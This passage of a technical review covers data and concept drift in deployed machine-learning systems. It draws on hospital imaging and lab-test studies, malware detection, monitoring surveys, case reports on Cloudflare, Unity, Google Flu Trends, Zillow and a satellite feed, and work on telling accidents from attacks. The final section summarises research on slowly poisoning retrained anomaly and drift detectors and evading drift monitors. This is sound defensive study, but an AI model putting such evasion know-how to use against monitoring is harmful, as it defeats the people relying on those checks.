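COVID-19 also changed what chest X-rays looked like. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) ran a model that detects 14 conditions on 239,235 past X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. A drift detector flagged the change some time after the first wave began, but the model's average AUC hardly changed.

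Kore and colleagues conclude that hospitals should monitor inputs as well as accuracy, since accuracy alone doesn't reveal drift. Somebody who only wants to know whether the model still works could instead conclude that an alarm about the inputs was no reason to stop using it. But average AUC can hide a decline in a single condition. If the AUC for one of 14 conditions fell by 0.14 and the others stayed the same, the average would drop by only 0.01. When the researchers simulated other shifts, such as more patients from one site, scores for individual conditions moved more than the averages did. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful* addresses what a hospital should do when input and accuracy monitoring disagree.

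In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to simulate the deployment of a model that predicts death within two weeks. They looked at three changes in laboratory testing. In one, two hospitals upgraded their test for troponin, a protein that signals heart damage. In the other two, a hospital changed how often it ordered a blood test, BNP in one case and D-dimer in the other.

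Experts warn about changes like the troponin upgrade, and Finlayson and colleagues list it among their examples of dataset shift. The Toronto detector found no shift after the upgrade. It did find one when doctors ordered fewer of the other two tests, and the model then got worse for some patients. Its AUC fell by 0.12 for people with respiratory diseases. The instruments still worked and the values were correct, but some of the values the model relied on stopped arriving.

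The missing alarm for troponin is weaker evidence than it looks. The detector monitors the model's outputs, so it can't detect a change in an input the model hardly uses. The upgrade also affected only two hospitals, which left less data for detecting it. Still, an engineer ranking the three changes by how alarming they sounded would probably have put troponin first.

Subasri and colleagues also updated the model whenever the detector raised an alarm, which significantly improved its predictions during the pandemic. This result is more encouraging for retraining than Nestor's, perhaps because the records kept the same format and codes, so the model could learn from new patients immediately.

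*Prospective validation and real-time implementation* followed a model that predicts deaths after surgery, running live on data from a hospital's record system. Its AUC was modestly lower than in the original study, and the automatic data transfers worked for every eligible case. The original study had included outpatients, who seldom die and are easy to rank as low-risk. The new one covered inpatients, whose risk is harder to rank, which may explain some of the decline.

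Separating such causes requires records of more than accuracy. *Validation is not enough*, a 2026 study of clinical models after deployment, sorts changes in performance into three overlapping kinds: those that come with time alone, with different patients, or from changes in how staff record data. To identify the last kind, it tracks how many inputs are missing, how late others arrive and which features are available. It also keeps each model's alert threshold fixed, so that a change in the number of missed cases can't come from a change in the threshold.

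### Malware and opponents who adapt

Malware writers, unlike patients, deliberately change a model's inputs to get past it, and they can often test a new program against a detector before releasing it. Malware detection is therefore the standard field for studying concept drift with an opponent.

The best-known replay in malware detection is *TESSERACT* (2019), in which Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues used about 129,000 Android apps with known dates. Earlier papers had reported F1 scores of up to 0.99. The paper argued that such results were inflated because researchers had shuffled old and new apps together and put an unrealistic share of malware into the test data.

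The second mistake is to test a detector on a higher proportion of malware than exists in the field. Its scores then fall when it is deployed, which can be mistaken for drift. Suppose a detector catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 2% of harmless apps. If half of the apps are malicious, 98% of its alarms are correct and its F1 score is 0.94. If only 10% are malicious, the same detection and false alarm rates mean that 83% of its alarms are correct and its F1 score is 0.87.

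Replays probably understate the problem in this field. Attackers wrote the archived malware to evade the detectors in use at the time, and they had no chance to adapt it to the detector under test. A bank has the same difficulty when it replays old payments through a new fraud model, because the thieves were trying to beat the old model.

### What practitioners remember

Interviews can reveal problems that no archive records. For a 2021 paper, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues at Google interviewed 53 people who build AI systems in India, the United States and parts of Africa. Of those interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", the paper's term for a chain of harmful effects that starts with a problem in the data and surfaces much later, often after deployment. The researchers found that the usual cause was neglect of careful data work, which earned teams much less credit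 than building models.

The 92% is a share of people, and the rate per project could be far lower. If each project has a 22% chance of a cascade, someone who has worked on ten projects has a 92% chance of having seen at least one. The researchers also chose people who worked in high-stakes areas such as health and farming, often where good data were scarce.

In *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers about how they keep models working. The engineers described practical habits more than statistical methods. They retrained often on fresh data, kept an old version of the model to fall back on, added hand-written rules to the model's outputs, and checked data going in and out. Like the nurses in Michigan, they also complained of too many alerts. Frequent retraining can make a drift detector less necessary, since the model is replaced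 before it gets old, but it also lets faulty data into the model sooner.

People are more likely to remember a failure that took a weekend to fix than an input that was wrong for an hour, and they can't report failures that nobody noticed. Interviews are therefore good evidence of what kinds of failure occur and how people respond, but poor evidence of how often failures occur. The focus groups of 2025 have the same limits, and one vivid story in a group may also prompt others like it.

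### How much monitoring anyone has tested

The 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues found little evidence on whether monitoring tools catch failures in deployed models. Of its 94 sources, 78 present a monitoring approach or tool, but only nine of these evaluated it in live production. Another 24 report tests on fixed datasets or with users in a controlled setting, and 45 report no formal evaluation.

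The counts look different once academic papers are separated from grey literature, a term that covers company websites, blogs and preprints.

| Evidence that the monitoring works | Academic papers | Grey literature |
|---|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 3 | 42 |
| Tests on fixed data or controlled user studies | 13 | 11 |
| Evaluation in live production | 8 | 1 |

A third of the academic papers tested their approach live, compared with one of the 54 grey sources. Most of the grey sources are product pages, which aren't written to report experiments and tend to give usage figures instead. One vendor reports that its product has monitored more than 10 billion model outputs, which shows that customers bought it but not that it found any faults.

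The evidence is thinnest for newer systems. Only grey literature covered how to monitor the quality of the documents that language models retrieve. Only two sources described monitoring concept drift, the fewest for any property, although it can't be detected from inputs alone. No source described monitoring a whole system, from the incoming data to the effect on the business. Without such monitoring, it is hard to trace a bad decision back to a broken feed.

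Naveed and colleagues left out approaches that no practitioner had built or used, so these counts mostly exclude laboratory experiments on drift detectors. After a trial on ten sources, two of the researchers each classified half of the rest alone. A few sources could belong in other rows, but too few to change the overall pattern.

Monitoring is no further along in medicine. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a 2026 feasibility study of a monitoring service shared between hospitals, found few recent reports on monitoring in routine operation. In September 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, asked the public for evidence on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use and detect its decline, but the request doesn't require anyone to monitor them. In January 2026, Okunola wrote in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction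 Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* that US and European regulators stress monitoring but don't specify a method for detecting a decline in performance.

### Where the field and the laboratory disagree

Field studies and experiments both show that many shifts are harmless. AUC on X-rays stayed steady during COVID-19, and in the experiments, likewise, detectors correctly flagged a change that did not reduce the model's performance.

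Results differ on how much data a detector needs to find a shift. In Rabanser's experiments, the best method found 47% of the artificial shifts from 100 images. When Kore and colleagues increased the share of men among the patients, their detector came nowhere near raising an alarm with 500 X-rays, and with 4,000 it needed an increase of 40%. Experimenters tend to use strong shifts, such as heavy noise or a missing class, while a hospital's patients change in milder ways. A small clinic may need months to collect 4,000 X-rays, and by then a warning is of little use.

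Retraining also worked better in experiments than in deployment. In the supply-chain experiments it reversed about 70% of the extra error, whereas Nestor's models still performed poorly after the change of software, even with yearly retraining. The experiments changed the values of the inputs but not their names or format. Retraining can adapt a model to larger numbers in a column, but it can't recover data that has moved to a column the model doesn't read.

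Publication bias may explain some of the disagreement. Researchers who propose a new detector have good reason to test it on shifts it can find. Reports on deployed models are skewed in both directions. A famous model's failure at a university hospital is publishable, while a little-known model that works as expected usually isn't, so failure looks more common than it is. Vendors hide failures by publishing their successes and seldom their faults. Models that a hospital quietly switches off also drop out of long-term studies, so those that researchers can follow for years are likely to be more robust.

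One can't calculate how far these biases cancel out. A better estimate would need a study that listed models on the day they went live and followed every one until it was retired, even if that happened after a month. None of the studies above started from such a list.

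## Case reports of systems that failed on their data

Companies and public agencies sometimes publish a detailed account of a single failure, usually because outsiders have already noticed it. These accounts can trace a fault from cause to repair, which interviews and replayed data rarely do. But the organisations writing them have reputations to protect, so it helps to check their explanations against the figures.

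### Cloudflare's oversized feature file

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between many websites and their visitors, speeding up pages and blocking attacks. On 18 November 2025 much of the network failed, and people who tried to open those websites got error pages. The services affected included X, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet outages. Cloudflare (2025) published an account the same day and called the outage its worst since 2019.

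The failure started with the data for a machine learning model that gives each request a bot score, an estimate of whether it comes from a person or an automated program. Cloudflare's customers can use the scores to block bots. The model's features are listed in a feature file. A database query rebuilds the file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to every machine in the network so that the model can keep up with new kinds of bot.

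At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database's permissions to make it more secure. The query looked up a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying a database. Until then it had returned only the columns in a database called "default". After the change, it also returned the underlying copies in a second database, "r0", so there were duplicates. The results were accurate, but whoever wrote the query had assumed that they would only ever cover one database.

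The model uses about 60 features, and the software reserves memory for at most 200. The new file exceeded that limit. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, which doesn't quite fit, because the number of features must have more than tripled to pass 200.

Cloudflare's proxy is the software that passes requests between visitors and websites, and the effect on a website depended on which version it used. The newer version crashed at the limit and returned errors. The older version kept running but wrongly gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots also blocked many real people, while customers who didn't use them noticed nothing.

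The false bot score of zero kept legitimate visitors out because it made them look like programs, whereas the false zero from the bank's location feed let thieves through. Here too, a marker for missing values would have let customers decide what to do when the score was unavailable.

The outage also temporarily cut off Cloudflare's email filter from a source of IP reputation data, which indicates whether an internet address has a history of abuse. The filter became less accurate at detecting spam, and some checks for newly created domains didn't trigger. Cloudflare observed no critical harm to customers but doesn't say how much accuracy the filter lost.

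#### From the first errors to the repair

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:20 or 11:28 | Websites begin to fail (Cloudflare gives both times) |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 11:32 to 13:05 | Staff investigate a storage service that is failing because of the proxy |
| 13:05 | Staff route two services around the newer proxy, which reduces the damage |
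| 13:37 | Staff are confident that the feature file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | Staff stop the production of new files and finish testing an old one |
| 14:30 | A good file reaches the whole network, and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | All services work normally |

Cloudflare detected the problem within 11 minutes but needed more than two hours to find the cause, partly because its engineers were updating the database cluster gradually. Each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the cluster ran the query, so the network recovered and failed again every few minutes. This pattern is unusual for an internal error, so staff at first suspected an attack.

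Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, went down by coincidence at about the same time, which made an attack look more likely. In an internal chat, staff worried that the outage might be the latest in a recent series of very large denial-of-service attacks, in which attackers flood a network with traffic.

Staff fixed the fault by putting a known good file into the distribution queue and restarting the proxy. When normal service returned, a backlog of login attempts overloaded the customer dashboard until about 15:30.

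Cloudflare planned to check the configuration files it generates as strictly as files from users, add more switches for turning off a feature across the whole network, and review how each part of the proxy handles errors. The stricter checks might have prevented this outage. A program could have compared each new file with the last one and kept the old file if the number of features had suddenly tripled. The bot scores would then have relied on a slightly outdated file for a few hours.

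Sending each file to a few machines first would also have limited the damage. But Cloudflare says it has to distribute the file quickly because attackers change their tactics quickly, so a slow rollout would delay its response to new attacks every day.

The crash began with a legitimate change to a database that a model's pipeline depended on. Google's engineers had warned about this kind of unstable dependency ten years earlier. It would also be reasonable to call the failure an ordinary software bug, since the duplicate rows contained no false information and the proxy crashed because of how it handled a file that was too long.

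### Unity's bad training data

Unity makes software for building video games and sells advertising inside games. According to the market commentary *Story Stocks*, its Audience Pinpointer product uses machine learning to decide how much to bid each time an advertising space becomes available. In Unity's *Q1 2022 Prepared Remarks* (2022), chief executive John Riccitiello told investors that two problems had hurt the advertising business.

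The first was a fault in Unity's platform that made Audience Pinpointer less accurate. The second was that part of Unity's training data had lost its value, partly because the company had taken in bad data from a large customer. Riccitiello didn't name the customer or say what was wrong with the data or how long Unity had been using it, so this case shows less about the mechanism than Cloudflare's does.

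Unity estimated the cost at about $110 million in 2022, with 60% of it in the second quarter, 30% in the third and 10% in the fourth. The estimate covers both faults and the delay to new products while engineers made repairs, so Unity did not attribute the whole amount to bad data. It leaves out the first quarter, although Riccitiello said the problems had already reduced revenue in February and March.

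The estimate was also a forecast, and the company had good reason to present its troubles as temporary. Three months later, Unity (2022) reported that revenue in the division that includes advertising had fallen 13% from a year earlier, to $158.5 million. It also lowered its revenue forecast for the year a second time, from $1,350–1,425 million to $1,300–1,350 million, though some of that cut may have had other causes.

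Unity recovered slowly because it had to rebuild the data before it could train and improve the models, and then had to wait for advertisers to spend more again. Cloudflare could replace a bad file with an earlier version, but a model trained on bad data has to be retrained on good data. An older copy of the model may help in the meantime if the market hasn't changed much since engineers trained it.

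The damage was also larger because Unity had come to rely more on Audience Pinpointer, which had grown quickly after Apple's privacy rules restricted the tracking of iPhone users. Riccitiello said the company had "built more for growth and less for resiliency", and that it was adding systems to monitor its data, raise alerts and recover from faults.

### Google Flu Trends and the changing search engine

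Google Flu Trends used people's searches to estimate what share of doctor visits in the United States were for flu-like illness. It was meant to predict the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which typically arrive about two weeks late. In February 2013 it made headlines because its estimates were more than double the CDC's.

The method was fragile from the start because Google's engineers chose from 50 million search terms the ones that best matched just 1,152 data points. With so many candidates, some will match by chance or because they follow the same seasons. Searches about high school basketball, a winter sport, matched well for this second reason. The engineers removed such terms by hand, but the model still partly detected winter instead of flu, and it missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which didn't follow the usual season.

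Google updated the model that year, but between August 2011 and September 2013 its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. Healthy people searching for flu after alarming news may explain part of the error in the winter of 2012–13, but this common explanation is a poor one for errors that lasted two years.

Changes to Google's search engine are a more likely cause. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun to suggest further searches, so someone who looked up flu might then look up treatments. In February 2012 it reported that it was listing possible diagnoses for symptoms such as fever and cough. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, closely tracked the model's errors. If the new suggestions made each sick person search more, the same amount of flu would produce a higher estimate.

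If so, another team at Google caused the concept drift by making an improvement for users that worsened the flu model. But the evidence is circumstantial, because Google never published the model's 45 search terms and outsiders could only study similar ones.

Google's labels arrived within weeks, an advantage that a bank with a fraud model lacks. The table compares three methods of estimating the current share of doctor visits for flu-like illness. The second method uses older CDC figures and the usual seasonal pattern.

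| Method | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends alone | 0.49 |
| Older CDC figures alone | 0.31 |
| Both combined | 0.23 |

The searches did contain useful information, since adding them to the CDC figures reduced the error by about a quarter. But Google Flu Trends lacked regular correction. One week's error was a good predictor of the next week's, so even a crude adjustment would have helped. For example, if the model had estimated 8% two weeks earlier and the CDC figure turned out to be 4%, Google could have halved the current estimate.

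Google announced changes to its Flu Trends model in October 2013. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, which evaluated the model over the following winter, concluded that the problems persisted.

### Zillow's disputed forecasts

Zillow, a US property website, ran a business called Zillow Offers that bought, renovated and resold homes. In November 2021, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It reduced the recorded value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter.

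Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032, so the write-down came to about $31,000 per home bought. Zillow planned to sell off about 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). That is about $400,000 each, so the write-down was roughly 8% of the price of a typical home. The acceptable range for the business's results per home was only plus or minus 2 percentage points, according to a letter to shareholders quoted by WRAL TechWire.

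Zillow's case can be read as concept drift. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". According to the letter, the business depended on forecasting prices three to six months ahead. In three and a half years it had gone through a pandemic, a temporary freeze in the housing market and a record rise in prices. A model trained on earlier years would have had no comparable events in its training data.

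But Zillow also gave reasons that had little to do with the model. National Mortgage Professional reported that when Zillow stopped signing new purchases in October, it blamed a backlog of renovations and "operational capacity constraints". ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* adds that the business would have needed too much capital.

The two kinds of explanation may be connected. A home that waits for builders goes on sale later, so a forecast that was accurate enough for three months has to stay accurate for six. With more builders, Zillow might have sold the same homes before its forecasts went wrong.

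A company that buys homes can also lose money with a model that is right on average. Suppose the model overvalues half of all homes by $20,000 and undervalues the rest by $20,000. If owners accept only the offers that are too high, the company overpays by $20,000 on every home it buys. The model's average error over all homes is zero, but the homes the company buys are a biased sample. Zillow didn't give this as a reason, though anyone who makes offers based on estimates faces the same problem.

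Outsiders would need the model's forecasts, the prices Zillow offered, and the prices the homes sold for to determine how much of the loss came from the model. The announcement omits all of these, as well as how far managers could depart from the model's prices to buy more homes. The case is good evidence that a business can depend too heavily on a forecast, but it doesn't show much about how fast models degrade.

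### A satellite feed with five days' notice

The owner of a data feed can also end it while it still works. The US military's Defense Meteorological Satellite Program (DMSP) has three old satellites whose microwave instruments help forecasters see the structure of storms through cloud. The Navy processes the data and passes them to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which includes the US weather service. On 25 June 2025 NOAA sent users a notice that the feed would end by 30 June. *Sudden loss of key US satellite data could send hurricane forecasting back*, from beSpacific, reproduces the notice.

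A Space Force official confirmed to E&E News' *Trump terminates satellite data considered crucial to storm forecasting* that the satellites and their instruments were fully functional, and the Defense Department would keep its own access. NOAA gave no reason at first. According to Radio Canada International's *U.S. to keep sharing satellite data, relief for sea ice researchers*, it then cited "a significant cybersecurity risk", while the Navy said the program didn't meet its requirements for modern information technology. If security was the real reason, a measure meant to prevent an attack would have deprived forecasters of the same data that an attacker might have cut off.

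Officials postponed the end of data distribution by a month and then reversed the decision. The Navy said it would keep distributing the data until the sensor failed or the program formally ended in September 2026 (Fletcher, 2025, *In reversal, Navy will share satellite data with NOAA until fall 2026*). But in *Defense Meteorological Satellite Program (DMSP) Data Distribution Extended Beyond July 31, 2025* (2025), NOAA limits support to a "best effort (8x5) basis", meaning eight hours a day, five days a week, and tells users to treat the feed as "data of opportunity".

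The feed had become unreliable before anyone announced its end. NSIDC, the US centre that archives snow and ice data, traces the gaps to late spring 2025, when the Defense Department lowered the priority of processing the data. The gaps continued in 2026. The table lists three outages from NOAA's *DMSP F-17 SSMI/S Outage* (2026), *SSMI/S data* (2026) and *DMSP SSMI/S data* (2026).

| Start of outage in 2026 | Day | Length |
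|---|---|---|
| 21 March | Saturday | 4 days 7 hours |
| 11 June | Thursday | 1 day 8 hours |
| 19 June | Friday, a public holiday | 4 days 5 hours |

The two long outages began on days off for staff on a five-day week, which may be why they lasted longer. In June, NOAA's *SSMI/S data* (2026) did not notify users that the data had stopped until about 23 hours later. A program that checked the age of the newest file could have alerted them much sooner.

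The satellites are now expected to operate longer than the Navy's statement suggested. Congress required the Space Force to keep them running as long as possible, and *USSF to Operate Legacy Weather Sats Until at Least 2028* in Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that they should last until at least 2028. This requirement doesn't settle whether the Navy will keep processing and distributing their data after September 2026.

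Some users moved away from the feed anyway. A sea ice record that began in 1978 stopped receiving new data at the end of 2025, and NSIDC refers users to data from AMSR2, a Japanese instrument. But NOAA (2026) announced in July that AMSR2's standard near-real-time data would end in September, when a newer instrument, AMSR3, took over. Anyone who had just adapted a model to AMSR2 would have to check it again within months.

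#### Other satellite outages in 2026

NOAA argued in 2025 that forecasters could manage without DMSP because they had many other sources. It singled out a microwave instrument that flies on three of its own satellites. One of the three, S-NPP, developed a fault on 1 June 2026. Three days later, NOAA's *S-NPP Data Delay* (2026) reported that scientific data production was still suspended. Engineers had planned to hand the recovered instruments over to calibration specialists before normal use, since a sensor's readings may change slightly after an outage.

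In July the weather satellite GOES-19 went into safe hold, a state in which a satellite shuts down most of its activity to protect itself, according to NOAA's *GOES-19 Safe Hold* (2026). WDBO's *Main hurricane-tracking satellite is out until further notice* (2026) reported the loss on 16 July, during the Atlantic hurricane season. DMSP, S-NPP and GOES-19 all had outages within about seven weeks. Nothing suggests a common cause, but a forecasting system that relies on one feed to cover for another has to allow for several feeds failing close together.

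None of these notices and reports gives a measured effect on any forecast, machine-learned or conventional. The predictions of harm in 2025 and NOAA's assurance that its other data were sufficient were both judgements. NASA's *SSMIS Data Collection to Continue into 2026* says only that the extension postponed the effects on IMERG, the agency's satellite-based estimate of rain and snow.

A data-denial experiment would give a clearer answer than comparing forecasts from before and during the outages, which would be inconclusive because the weather also differed.

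### The cases side by side

The table covers the five cases with the fullest accounts. "Diagnosis" means finding the cause, which can take much longer than noticing that something is wrong.

| Case | What failed | Onset | Time to diagnosis | Harm | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, 2025 | A query duplicated rows in a feature file | Minutes | Just over 2 hours | About 3 hours of errors on many websites | Restored an older file |
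| Unity, 2022 | Bad customer data entered training, and a platform fault reduced accuracy | Weeks | Not disclosed; public by May | About $110 million, including delays to products | Rebuilt the data and retrained |
| Google Flu Trends, 2011–2013 | Search behaviour changed, probably because the search engine did | Months | About 18 months until the headlines; cause never confirmed | Flu estimates up to twice the official figure or more | Changed the model |
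| Zillow, 2021 | Price forecasts were too high, and resales were slow | Months | Cause still disputed | Write-down of $304 million | Closed the business |
| DMSP, 2025–2026 | The owner planned to end the feed, and outages followed | Five days' notice, then sudden outages | Planned end announced; causes of the outages not given | Gaps in the data; no measured effect on forecasts | Extended the feed; some users switched |

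The failure that stopped the software was the easiest to notice and repair. Engineers can see at once from an error page that something is wrong, and when the page disappears, they know their repair has worked. Google Flu Trends, by contrast, kept producing plausible numbers, and so did the older Cloudflare proxies, which returned zeros. There are only five cases, though, so this pattern could be a coincidence, and diagnosis is measured differently across the accounts.

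The harms aren't comparable either. Unity's $110 million is revenue it expected to lose, while Zillow's $304 million is a loss in the value of homes it owned. Cloudflare's three-hour outage affected thousands of other businesses, whose losses aren't included in its account of the outage.

### Why published cases cannot give a failure rate

These failures became public for reasons that don't apply to most failures. Millions of people saw Cloudflare's error pages. Unity and Zillow had shareholders who wanted poor results explained. The CDC published figures that anyone could compare with Google's, and NOAA routinely tells its users about interruptions. A private bank whose fraud model gets slightly worse for three months may not notice the decline, and may have no reason to tell anyone about it.

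Suppose, for illustration, that companies publish one in 10 of the data failures that crash a service, but only one in 1,000 of those that make a model less accurate. Ten published cases of each kind would then represent 100 crashes and 10,000 drops in accuracy. A reader who counted the published cases would think the two were equally common.

A failure rate also requires a count of the systems that could have failed, including those that worked. Nobody knows how many deployed models use a feature file or data bought from an outside source. Collecting more incident reports wouldn't supply that count, because a model that runs for five years without trouble doesn't lead to a report.

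Even for a single feed, the choice of period can distort the measured downtime. The DMSP feed was down for 46% of the time between the start of the first June outage in 2026 and the end of the second. But that period begins and ends with an outage, so the percentage was bound to be high. Estimating how often the feed fails would require choosing the period first, such as a whole year, and then counting every interruption in it.

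Engineers can still test their systems against a reported failure without knowing how common it is. A bank can feed its pipeline a file with every row duplicated, or withhold the merchant scores for four days over a public holiday, and see what its fraud model does.

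## Telling an accident from an attack

Suppose the average distance in a bank's payment data halves overnight. The bank would want to know whether its location feed has failed or somebody has tampered with it, because the answer affects whom it calls and whether it can trust its other data. In their 2025 guidance, the NSA and its partners advise that slow, gradual changes are more likely to come from drift, and abrupt, dramatic ones from an attempt to compromise the model. They reason that attackers often want a large effect quickly, while drift usually begins with small losses of accuracy.

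This reasoning holds for some attackers. For example, a gang that sends a vendor false reports to prepare for one weekend of fraud gains little by spreading the reports over a year.

### Testing the speed rule

The agencies' examples of drift don't fit the rule well. When a feed switches from miles to kilometres, every distance jumps at once by a factor of 1.6. A merger can change who opens which files from one day to the next. The remaining example, a new type of malware, may spread quickly or slowly, and it is the work of attackers even though the guidance counts it as drift.

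Many of the accidents in earlier sections were abrupt too, such as the hospital's change of record software. At Cloudflare, staff wrongly suspected an attack because the failures were sudden and came and went.

Most abrupt changes may be accidents even if most attacks are abrupt. Suppose, for illustration, that a bank records 200 abrupt changes in its data each year and that two of them are attacks. If the bank knows only that a change was abrupt, it should put the chance of an attack at 1%. Suppose it also records 1,000 gradual changes, one of which is an attack, for a chance of 0.1%. The speed rule is then correct as a comparison, since an abrupt change is ten times as likely to be an attack. But a bank that treated every abrupt change as an attack would be wrong 99% of the time and would still miss one of the three attacks.

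A match with a known software release or vendor notice may be a better clue than speed. Suppose the bank compares the 200 abrupt changes with its log of releases and notices. If 180 of the 198 accidents match an entry and neither attack does, 20 unexplained changes remain, and the chance that any one of them is an attack rises from 1% to 10%. The clue is weaker if attackers time their changes to match releases.

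### Attackers who take their time

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) gave a counterexample to the other half of the rule, that gradual change suggests drift, 16 years before the guidance was published. The researchers studied a detector that learns a large computer network's normal traffic pattern and raises an alarm when traffic departs from it. They tested whether an attacker could add traffic in advance so that the detector would later miss a denial-of-service attack. Some of the same researchers describe the results in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), a different work from NIST's catalogue of the same title.

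When the attacker had one week to prepare, extra traffic averaging 10% raised the share of attacks the detector missed from about 4% to 28%. In a longer test, the detector retrained every week on the previous week's traffic, after discarding whatever it had flagged as abnormal. The attacker began with a little extra traffic and gradually increased it. Each week looked normal compared with the week before, so the detector learned to accept traffic it would once have flagged. Faster increases worked within a few weeks, while slower ones took many weeks but were harder to notice.

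An operator who followed the speed rule would mistake this attack for drift. The guidance's remedy for drift is to update the model regularly with current data, and this attack depends on those updates.

Rubinstein and colleagues also built a defence that replaces the detector's calculations with ones that unusual data affects less. According to Huang and colleagues, it substantially reduces the effect of the poisoned traffic.

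There is a limit to what patience can achieve. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed the simple detector from Barreno's work, which treats everything within a fixed radius of the average as normal, but they let it forget old data. An attacker who supplies only part of the new data has to work against the honest part, which keeps pulling the average back. The further the average moves, the stronger the pull becomes. If ν is the attacker's share of the data, the two forces balance at

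largest shift = ν / (1 − ν)

where the shift is measured in radii. With 10% of the data, an attacker can move the average by about 0.11 radii, however long he waits.

Kloft and Laskov compared this limit with 20 real kinds of attack on web servers. The attacks lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the detector's boundary, so an attacker would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic to get them accepted. When they simulated one attack that required 15.2% in theory, the attack failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%.

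Supplying a tenth of a popular website's traffic is expensive, but supplying a tenth of a vendor's reports on a small shop may be much cheaper if the vendor has only 20. For a detector of this kind, the share of data a stranger can supply is a better guide to the danger than how fast the data change.

### Drift detectors with an opponent

*Approaches to adversarial drift* (Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues, 2013) covers change that an opponent causes. Baqazi, in slides with the same title, defines adversarial drift as changes designed to evade a classifier immediately or to make later evasion easier. Most methods for handling drift weren't built for this. They assume that the change is benign and that updating the model will fix it, as Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) point out in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*.

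Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, argue that existing detectors can't tell real drift from drift that an attacker has faked, because they measure how much the data have changed without analysing what the new data contain. They distinguish single corrupted rows from a coherent false pattern, such as a few hundred invented payments that resemble one another. A false pattern is harder to filter out because its rows don't look like outliers. It can make a model learn the false pattern or stop it from adapting to real drift. It can also waste the time of investigators, who tend to label the rows that look new.

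Korycki and Krawczyk's detector is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct typical rows and raises an alarm when the trend in its reconstruction errors changes. To resist poisoning, it limits the influence of extreme rows on its training and switches off inputs that look corrupted. They compared it with five standard detectors on 12 data streams of at least a million rows each. In one experiment they gave 5% to 25% of the rows wrong labels, and in another they inserted 10 to 100 false patterns of 250 rows each.

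The new detector came first on every stream in both experiments. With wrong labels, its robustness score averaged 0.82, compared with 0.66 for the best of the other five. With false patterns, the averages were 0.75 and 0.46. The paper defines this score as the share of performance lost, which would make the new detector the worst of the six, so the figures presumably show the share that remained.

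That is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that the detector can identify an attack. The experiments measured how accurate a model stayed when the detector's alarms triggered its updates, not whether the detector correctly identified the cause of each alarm. Korycki and Krawczyk also had to create the attacks themselves because no benchmark with real ones existed, and they didn't tailor them to the new detector the way a determined opponent would.

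#### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments give little reason to treat a drift alarm as a sign of poisoning. In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) poisoned the training data of models that detect attacks on networks of small connected devices, then counted the alarms from a common drift detector that tracks how far apart a model's mistakes are. The table gives some of the counts. The last two models in the table each combine many decision trees.

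| Model | Poisoning | Alarms with clean data | With 40% of rows poisoned | With all rows poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | Wrong labels | 13 | 13 | 10 |
| Single decision tree | Noise in the features | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Leveraging bagging | Wrong labels | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| Leveraging bagging | Noise in the features | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Streaming random patches | Wrong labels | 2 | 5 | 7 |

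Alarms rose steadily with the amount of poison only in the last row. The single tree set off 13 alarms both on clean data and when the attack had changed 40% of the labels. Its accuracy was 94.2% both times, and its other scores match those of a model that always gives the more common answer. The poison probably did not change the tree's answers, which would explain why a detector that tracks mistakes raised no more alarms.

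An attacker may have to get past a drift detector as well as the model. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, simulated a company whose analysts inspect the 500 files that its drift detector rates least familiar. An attack succeeded only if the classifier labelled the malware harmless and the detector left it out of those 500. Stronger attacks sometimes backfired because they made the malware look less familiar, though this depended on how the detector worked. An attacker facing such a detector therefore has a reason to keep changes small, and attacks that get past a monitor for dramatic changes will tend to be classed as drift under the speed rule.

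Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved that some attacks leave no guaranteed defence of a common type. They studied models that learn from one batch of data after another, with a penalty that keeps each new version close to the last. What a defender can guarantee depends on the attack:

- If the attacker poisons a fixed share of all batches and shifts the data in a consistent way, there is no general guarantee that the model will end up right, even if each change is limited in size. Poisoned batches can look statistically the same as honest change.
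- If the attacker poisons a fixed share of batches with random noise, a guarantee is possible only when the noise is limited.
- If the attacker poisons only a fixed number of batches, however long the model keeps learning, a guarantee is possible even when the changes are huge.

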